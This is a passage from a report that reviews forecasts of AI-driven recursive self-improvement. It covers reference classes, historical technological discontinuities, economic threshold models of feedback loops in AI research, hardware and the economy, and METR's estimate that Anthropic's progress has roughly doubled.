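A forecaster might get ten cases by counting only ambitious laboratories like Engelbart's, and a thousand by counting every company that has used its own tools to make better tools. A forecaster could choose either list honestly, but the resulting estimates differ by a factor of more than eighty.

The 75% figure has a different weakness, which is that natural selection and human thought come to mind because they changed the world, while new kinds of search that came to nothing are easy to forget. Animals learn too, but as Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate, whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies, so cats' brains have had little cumulative effect. EURISKO was arguably another new kind of search. Adding these two failures reduces the estimate to 50%. The outcomes also differ between the classes, since transforming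 a planet over millions of years is not the same as one project taking over.

People disagree about which past cases to compare advanced AI with, a dispute Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". Kurzweil compared it with Moore's law, and Hanson compared it with farming and industry. An online commenter grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky thought that only the dawn of life was comparable in size, but not similar enough to extrapolate from. He argued that when everyone finds a different class obvious, the new case is probably too different from all of them to extrapolate from. He conceded that people also disagree about causal models, but they can at least break a model into parts and check those against evidence.

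Daniel Kokotajlo goes further in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, which asks people to stop using the term. Someone had told him that we have to rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AI takeoff. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if we had seen several.

He found that people used "outside view" for many methods besides comparison with a reference class, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of the term's uses involve a reference class. People then trust the other methods because reference classes have a good reputation. He still recommends most of these methods in the right circumstances, but wants people to say which one they are using.

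He reserves "reference class" for a large set of closely matching cases and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard, Hanson's growth modes are a trend extrapolation from a few data points, and the comparison with the dawn of life is an analogy. Neither has the experimental support that the Christmas shopping result has.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

A larger set of cases exists for the narrower question of how often technologies improve suddenly. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for inventions that might have caused a sudden jump in progress. The group chose ways to measure progress, extended the earlier trend, and expressed each jump as the number of years it was ahead of that trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention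 took it to 800. That is a hundred years' progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The group called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the past trend.

A study of 38 trends found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them, or 32%. Ten events caused all of these jumps. One was the invention of the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

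The group picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat 32% as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those would meet the stricter standard, as its author assumes for the comparison, the figure falls to 8%. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but not so rare that a forecaster can dismiss one in AI without considering it.

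However, a jump in one measure need not have a transformative effect. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but ran at a loss for years and ended up laying telegraph cable. Conversely, the printing press caused no clear jump in the number of books, but their doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. Jumps of ten years or more were also much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaging 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 for other trends.

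Some jumps happened when smooth progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When one did in 1919, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. Grace thinks that people who watched the trend in rocket speeds could have foreseen a similar jump when missiles first became able to cross the ocean. They would have needed to understand the causes well enough to know which threshold mattered.

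Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

The only two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps of even ten years' progress. Two trends are too few to show much, and both come from a time when AI did little to build its successors. The group also didn't sort its cases by whether a feedback loop was at work. The study therefore offers some evidence about how sudden progress might be, but little about whether a self-improving process would stay contained.

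### The record as a starting probability

Even an imperfect reference class can give a forecaster a starting probability to revise with evidence about the new case. Suppose the record of contained loops leads a forecaster to put a 1% chance on an AI loop escaping containment. The forecaster then learns something about AI that is ten times as likely if the loop will escape as if it will stay contained. The odds of escape rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%.

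The starting estimate still matters a great deal. The same evidence would raise an estimate of 0.1% to only about 1%, but one of 1/12 to nearly 50%. A forecaster can also mistakenly count the same fact twice. One who puts AI in the class of new search processes because AI can redesign its own thinking has already counted that fact, and cannot raise the estimate again for the same reason.

Hanson's 1% and Yudkowsky's 10% estimates from 2008 are closer than they look, because evidence eleven times more likely under one view than under the other would move someone from the first to the second. A good causal argument could plausibly move a reasonable person that far, but so could a bad argument that the person found convincing.

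The past cases also suggest what evidence to look for, because each contained loop had identifiable causes of containment. A forecaster can check whether these apply to AI:

- Does AI research keep finding new kinds of improvement, or is it using up a fixed stock, as a compiler does?
- How much of the work of AI research can AI do, and does the rest set the pace, as it did in chip design?
- Can AI systems choose promising research directions, which EURISKO did badly, as well as carry out the ones that people choose?
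- Does an AI project depend on a wide community of users, as Engelbart's did?

The old cases are good evidence that the AI loop will stay contained too if the causes that contained them still apply, and weaker evidence if they don't. Direct measurements of the loop's strength can answer several of these questions at once. Working through the list combines past cases with causal reasoning, which is probably better than relying entirely on either.

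Past cases cannot set an upper limit on a loop with different causes. Over a thousand years, chemical explosives all stayed within a factor of four of each other in power, but this put no limit on a bomb that drew its energy from atomic nuclei. A new mechanism does not guarantee a large effect, however, as EURISKO had one and still stalled. A forecaster has to look at how strong the AI loop is and whether its gains grow or shrink with each cycle.

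## When AI that improves AI speeds up by itself

When AI is used to improve AI, the gains grow with each cycle if each improvement leads to a larger one, and shrink if it leads to a smaller one. Economists can state the condition for runaway growth exactly, but the numbers needed to check it are much less certain because AI companies keep most of them private.

### The core loop

Cunningham and colleagues call the main feedback loop in AI research the core loop. It has three steps:

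1. Better algorithms make models more capable. Algorithms count as better if a company can train an equally good model with less computing power. By this measure they improved about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, for a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-2.
2. More capable models add to a company's research effort, by writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms, and the cycle starts again.

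AI progress can speed up by itself only if this core loop keeps accelerating it with a fixed number of people and chips. The loop would have to outweigh diminishing returns, which would probably slow progress down without help from AI. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research.

### Three possible outcomes

In the simplest version of the model, the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*, improves at a rate proportional to *A* raised to some power *E*. This power combines the help researchers get from better AI models with the growing difficulty of their work.

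Doubling *A* therefore multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^*E*. But the next doubling is also a bigger job, since going from 2 to 4 takes twice as much improvement as going from 1 to 2. Each doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^*E* times as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the next three go like this:

| Value of *E* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
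| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | Growth fades |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | Self-sustaining acceleration |

*E* has two parts. The first, *d*, is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. The second is the core loop, which is a product of three elasticities. Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by *c* percent, 1% more capability raises research effort by *b* percent, and 1% more research effort raises the speed of improvement by *a* percent. Progress accelerates if

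*d* + *a* × *b* × *c* > 1.

As long as *d* is below one, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − *d* turns this into

[*a* ÷ (1 − *d*)] × *b* × *c* > 1.

The term in brackets is the return to research, which is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve if research effort rises by 1% and stays there. It already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The other two terms measure how much research effort responds to capabilities and how much capabilities respond to algorithms. The product of all three is the strength of the loop. The condition holds if a doubling of algorithmic efficiency eventually leads to more than one further doubling.

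Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, which has a similar threshold. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and grows until something stops it if each causes more than one, so a small change in that average can make an enormous difference. Below the threshold, a reactor with an outside source of neutrons settles at a steady multiple of what the source alone would produce, because each neutron from the source starts a short chain of splits. In AI research, new staff and new chips act as the outside source.

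### Is the loop above the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate each term. They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and chips. Each 1% increase in research effort has therefore produced a gain of about 1% in algorithmic efficiency.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. They estimate the response of capabilities to algorithms at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The 6.5 looks large only because of the index's scale. A different scale would change this term and the next one in opposite directions, so their product would stay the same.

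The remaining term is how much each point on the index adds to research effort. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to make research more than about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that.

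To estimate the actual figure, the economists start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

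The estimated strength of the loop is therefore 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.585. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, which raises research effort by about half. That extra effort eventually multiplies algorithmic efficiency by another 1.5. The next cycle multiplies it by 1.27, and the gains keep shrinking.

Progress would slow if staff and chips stopped growing, but while they grow, the loop amplifies their effect. Suppose their growth would improve algorithms by 10% a year without help from AI. The first trip round the loop adds 5.85 percentage points, the second adds 3.4 and the third adds 2, and the total, including the original 10%, approaches 24%. The loop multiplies growth by 1 ÷ (1 − strength), which here is 1 ÷ 0.415, or about 2.4.

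This multiplier is the report's own calculation from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. It assumes that the elasticities stay constant and that the loop has taken full effect. The baseline is a world in which AI gives researchers no help. Today's pace already includes part of the gain, so the multiplier is not a forecast that progress will become 2.4 times as fast as it is now.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. But their figure for algorithmic progress, a tripling each year, covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They also list an estimate by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI that progress across the whole process is tenfold a year. The table, also the report's own calculation, shows how much the estimate depends on these two figures.

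| Assumptions | Strength of the loop | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity gain, algorithms improve threefold a year | 0.585 | Multiplied by 2.4 |
| Twofold productivity gain, algorithms improve threefold a year | 0.28 | Multiplied by 1.4 |
| Fourfold productivity gain, algorithms improve tenfold a year | 1.2 | Self-sustaining acceleration |
| Twofold productivity gain, algorithms improve tenfold a year | 0.59 | Multiplied by 2.4 |

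Changing just one uncertain number can turn the loop's modest boost into runaway acceleration, so no one has good reason to be sure that AI research is below the threshold.

The strength has probably been rising too. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the later points probably helped more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also leaves out loops that run through other areas, such as chip design and the wider economy.

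### Steps that could weaken the loop

The strength could also fall as models improve, if AI speeds up some parts of the work and not others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that process's efficiency cuts the total from 100 units to 75. Doubling it again cuts the total to 62.5. Further improvements can never bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect this sort of imbalance to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can help with the neglected part.

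Human judgement may be one of the neglected parts. In a test that METR published in July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run. Salvaggio describes another test from the same summer, in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference papers. They could do the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed.

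However, models seem to be getting better at judgement. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers, Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, but the result suggests that human judgement will slow the loop less than it does now.

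If good data is scarce, better algorithms could improve AI capabilities less. Much recent progress comes from training models on problems with answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and coding. Training data of this kind is harder to produce for work with no clear right answer, so the gains may stay narrow. Better filtering of internet text is probably a one-off gain, whereas AI could help to design new training problems indefinitely.

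Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, a company with a fixed stock of chips would eventually gain nothing from better algorithms until it bought more chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If chips became scarce, researchers or their AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that work well with fewer.

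### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The most disputed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so adding more researchers doesn't help much if they all have to wait for the same computers. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than for the final training of models it released.

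Perhaps a large number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by planning their experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out using data on staff, wages, computing prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

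Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to staff. Whitfill and Wu measured how the companies responded using the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages go up by 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above one, researchers and computing can largely replace each other. If it is below one, adding researchers without adding computing helps less and less, and the available chips eventually limit progress.

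Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power replace each other easily. But that version doesn't account for experiments growing along with AI models. Testing an idea for a very large model may require training one nearly as large. In a second version, they replaced raw computing power with the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

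The two versions give different results because the first uses the price of a unit of computing and the second uses the price of a full-size experiment. A unit of computing became much cheaper, but models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing, which means they were buying more of something that had become cheap under the first version, but paying more for something they could not do without under the second.

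If the first version is right, software alone could produce explosive growth, as long as ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If the second is right, software alone could do so only if progress would also explode with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was one third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, so only changes in staff numbers could reveal substitution. They acknowledge that the assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong.

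A more direct approach is to ask how large experiments need to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the bottleneck remains if that fraction stays fixed, because the number of experiments still stops growing. But if AI systems kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the limit would keep rising. AI companies could measure this by checking how often results from small models hold up in large ones.

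### Why each round would have to get shorter

Even a loop above the threshold may not produce an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, where capabilities reach infinity at a fixed date. The equation does predict infinite efficiency when *E* is 1.5, because the doubling times in the earlier table shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months.

Ord shows that this depends on the unrealistic assumption that every small improvement immediately starts helping with the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can never fall below one week, for example, only a finite number of cycles can take place before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is also finite, however quickly the gains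 per cycle increase.

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time approaches zero quickly enough. If the rounds last one year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a fixed gain per round is enough. But if they last one year, then a half, a third, a quarter, and so on, the total time grows without limit, and no rate of gain per round is enough.

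Real loops vary enormously in length. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, improving the pretraining of a new model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of gains quickly if nothing else improves, and the slow ones to reach a minimum length. He thinks that in a plausible explosion, growth would speed up as machines took over from people, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off near some limit.

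None of this makes such an explosion safe. Suppose a system doubles its capabilities in each round, and the rounds shorten from six months to one month and stay there. Annual growth would rise from fourfold to about 4,000-fold and then hold steady. A limit on generation time therefore rules out capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, but not a transformative effect.

In Ord's example, capabilities rise by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, they would still be finite at every date. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. A drop in these times could give an earlier warning than the capabilities of finished models.

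### Why lines of code are a poor guide

According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude writes most of the company's new code and helped each engineer add about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures look like evidence of a very strong loop, and there would be little doubt about its strength if research had also sped up eightfold.

But the number of lines goes up when AI writes a long solution where a person would have written a short one, or when engineers build minor tools they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. And even if all the code were useful, writing it is only part of research. Researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean. If coding takes 30% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.4 times as fast.

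Workers' own estimates also support this. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The gain in value is closer to what the core loop needs and is well below the fourfold gain behind the 9% estimate. But the survey was not limited to AI researchers, and people often misjudge their own productivity. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave the company's staff survey little weight, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

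Experiments should be more reliable, but they have become hard to run. When METR (2026) tried to compare developers working with and without AI, some developers left out tasks they did not want to do without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate AI's effect.

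### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its autumn 2026 assessment, METR avoided some of these problems by measuring how fast the models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

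The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounded this to a doubling and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies partly on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. The estimate also depends on the shape of the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That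 would still be an acceleration, but some of the apparent doubling would come from a single increase in model size.

METR got the lower figure of 1.4 by including other companies' models. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look too fast. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case 1.4 would be the misleading number.

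METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. If both numbers are right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution, so AI is making its progress roughly 1.6 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that analysis to tell whether Whitfill and Wu's first or second model is closer to the truth.

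Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

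A doubling in the rate of progress does not show which side of the mathematical threshold Anthropic is on. A fading loop with a strength of 0.585 could eventually more than double it, while a loop just above the threshold might look much the same in its first year. To tell them apart, someone would have to subtract the effects of new staff and chips and check whether progress was still speeding up. METR saw figures on headcount and training compute, but Anthropic would have to publish more of them before outsiders could repeat the calculation.

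## How fading loops can accelerate together

The loop that Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.585 runs entirely inside AI research, with a fixed supply of people and chips. But AI can also help engineers design better chips, and the money it earns can pay for more of them. Each of these loops might fade on its own, but Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, showed that such loops can accelerate together if they strengthen each other enough. The paper defines explosive growth as growth that outruns any exponential curve.

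### Two research fields that help each other

Take two fields, software (the algorithms behind AI) and hardware (the computing power that a given sum of money buys). Better hardware lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers, which speeds up work on software. Better software makes AI workers cheaper or more capable, and some of them can work on the next chips. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, and leaving out the constants that set the units, the simplest version of the model is:

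growth rate of *S* = *H*^*p* ÷ *S*^*m*

growth rate of *H* = *S*^*q* ÷ *H*^*n*

*S* and *H* are the levels of software and hardware. The powers *m* and *n* measure diminishing returns. A 1% improvement in software lowers its own growth rate by *m* percent, because the easier ideas are gone, and *n* is the equivalent for hardware. The powers *p* and *q* measure spillovers. A 1% improvement in hardware raises the growth rate of software by *p* percent, and a 1% improvement in software raises the growth rate of hardware by *q* percent.

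Without spillovers, both growth rates sink towards zero. With them, growth keeps speeding up if

*p* × *q* > *m* × *n*.

Suppose that diminishing returns are 0.5 for software and 0.2 for hardware, and that both spillovers are 0.4. If hardware becomes 1% better, software research speeds up by 0.4%. It stays faster until the extra progress has made further progress harder by the same amount, which happens when software is 0.8% better than it would have been (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The better software speeds up hardware research by 0.32%, and diminishing returns cancel this only when hardware is a further 1.6% better. This is larger than the initial 1% improvement, and the next round produces a larger one again. The condition is met because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which exceeds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

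If both spillovers are 0.3 instead, the 1% gain in hardware leads to a 0.6% gain in software, which in turn leads to a gain of only 0.9% in hardware. The pair fades because the product of the spillovers is 0.09, just below 0.10.

Someone who tracked only the software in the accelerating pair could at first conclude that the loop was fading. Suppose software and hardware start out growing at the same rate. By the time both have roughly doubled, software's growth rate has fallen by about 7% and hardware's has risen by about 15%. Software speeds up only later, once hardware has pulled further ahead.

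The link between the fields also matters to the dispute about experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's less favourable version, software research stalls because AI researchers run short of computing power. A hardware loop would supply more, though slowly.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, splits hardware further into chip technology and chip production. If the software loop is too weak to drive an explosion, software and chip technology together might still be strong enough. If they aren't, adding AI-driven improvements in chip production might be enough.

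### The loop through the economy

A wider loop of this kind may have driven much of human history. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology fed more people. Another economist, Charles Jones, suggested in 1995 that although ideas were getting harder to find, technology had kept growing exponentially because it had allowed the population to grow exponentially too.

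That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more machines that do research even if its population doesn't grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that growth is explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

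Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model, where self-sustaining acceleration requires three channels to total more than one. The first channel is the core loop inside AI research. In the second, economic output pays for the chips and data that companies use to train models, and in the third, it pays for the computing power they use in research. If the core loop really is 0.585, the two economic channels need to total only slightly more than 0.415.

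Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the economic channels, which would take five more elasticities, but their figures can be used for a rough check of the channel that runs through training chips. They measure algorithmic progress by the computing power it saves, so 1% more computing power for training should raise capabilities about as much as 1% better algorithms. For a company that spends a constant share of its revenue on training chips, this channel would close the gap on its own if each extra point on the capabilities index raised revenue by more than about 6%.

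A fast-growing AI company may well exceed that, and Cunningham and colleagues think it self-evident that such loops are already running within single firms. But much of a company's new revenue may come from customers who are still adopting its existing models, which would make the loop look stronger than it is. A single company can also get more chips by outbidding its rivals, while the industry as a whole can get more only if more are made.

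### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues collect the links between any number of fields in a table. As Cunningham and colleagues present it, each entry is the percentage by which 1% more of one thing, such as hardware, raises the yearly additions to another, such as software. Applying the table repeatedly to an improvement eventually multiplies it by the same factor each time, called the dominant eigenvalue. Growth accelerates by itself if this factor is above one. In the example with two fields, it is about 1.08 with spillovers of 0.4 and about 0.99 with spillovers of 0.3.

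To apply the condition to the real economy, Davidson and colleagues put the rate of diminishing returns at 3.1 for the economy's general technology, about 1 for AI software and 0.2 for hardware. At these rates, the wider economy would need nearly nine times as much research effort to keep growing at the same rate after its technology had doubled. Software would need about twice as much, and hardware only about 15% more.

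Given these estimates, growth becomes explosive if AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. If AI automates tasks only in hardware research, it has to do 20% of them to have the same effect.

The 20% follows from the 0.2. If hardware improves by 1%, the same budget can run 1% more AI workers. If those workers do 20% of the tasks in hardware research, total research effort rises by 0.2%, which exactly offsets the effect of diminishing returns. With any larger share, each hardware improvement adds more research effort than is needed to offset them.

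The two-field condition helps explain the 13% threshold. If AI did the same share of software and hardware research, and nothing else, the threshold would be about 17%. Adding the economic loop and AI's help with research in other sectors lowers it to 13%.

This result depends mostly on hardware. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods. Growth would also speed up well before the threshold, since automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

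Figures from AI companies are not directly comparable with these thresholds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. That is twice the 13%, but it covers one company's work, nearly all of it on software. Davidson and colleagues estimate that automating a given share of software research counts only a fifth as much as automating the same share of hardware research. Anthropic's figure is also little evidence of how much AI has automated the work of people who design chips or run chip factories.

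### Why crossing the threshold would not be sudden

The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how soon anyone would notice. In the two-field example with spillovers of 0.4, suppose that software is improving by 20% a year and hardware by 30%. The pair is above the threshold, but each growth rate would take about 25 years to double. If both fields started ten times as fast, the doubling would take only two and a half years. Starting speed is relevant here because AI software is already improving fast.

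Davidson and colleagues' simulations also cover periods of years. In one, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output goes to infinity within six years. Two others have delays of 16 and 9 years after the economy crosses the threshold. An economy only just above the threshold might take many decades.

Even these times may be too short, because the six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues point out, but manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years. Forethought expects companies to automate the software loop first and chip production last, and new chip factories have the longest delays. Cunningham and colleagues add that shortages of electricity or capital could limit the supply of computing power.

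An early model shows how much depends on these delays. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined researchers who run on the chips they improve, as Yudkowsky did later. If the first doubling of computing speed took two years and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, speed would become infinite after four years. Ord objects that there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips, especially one that needs a new method.

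As with a single loop, a minimum building time would not stop the acceleration, but it could make it uneven. Software might improve in a burst and then slow down for several years while companies build the factories and power plants that it needs.

### How far to trust the thresholds

The thresholds assume that tasks substitute for one another fairly well, so that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. This is probably the main reason 13% looks so low. Machines have taken over far more than 13% of the work people did in 1900, and growth did not explode. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but find that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

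The software estimate is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues used a return to research of 1, which is equivalent to a rate of diminishing returns of 1 because each number is the inverse of the other. Chan and colleagues report higher returns from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of three areas of AI research. The study's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals stretch from 0.38 to 3.2. If AI did all the research and the return stayed near the central estimates, software progress could accelerate without hardware improvements. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if nothing else got in the way, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

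The table applies the two-field condition to different estimates. It leaves out the economic loop, so its thresholds are somewhat higher than the paper's.

| Diminishing returns in software | Diminishing returns in hardware | Share of research that AI must do in both fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 14% |
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

Varying the software estimate across most of its plausible range hardly changes the threshold, but doubling the hardware estimate raises it from 17% to 29%. The claim that a little automation would be enough therefore depends mainly on hardware research remaining as productive as it has been.

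One reason to doubt that it would is the way past returns to research are measured. Davidson and colleagues take these returns from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom's figures measure research by the money spent on it, which pays for laboratories and equipment as well as people. AI would mainly add the equivalent of more people. If chip researchers then had to queue for the same test equipment, each extra researcher would achieve less than the 0.2 implies.

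Another source of error could lead the estimates to understate the combined strength of the linked loops. If some past gains from better algorithms depended on bigger computers, the software loop is weaker on its own than the estimates suggest, but the spillover from hardware to software is stronger.

The model also assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of them work at once.

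The outcome therefore depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, growth explodes later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

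## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work

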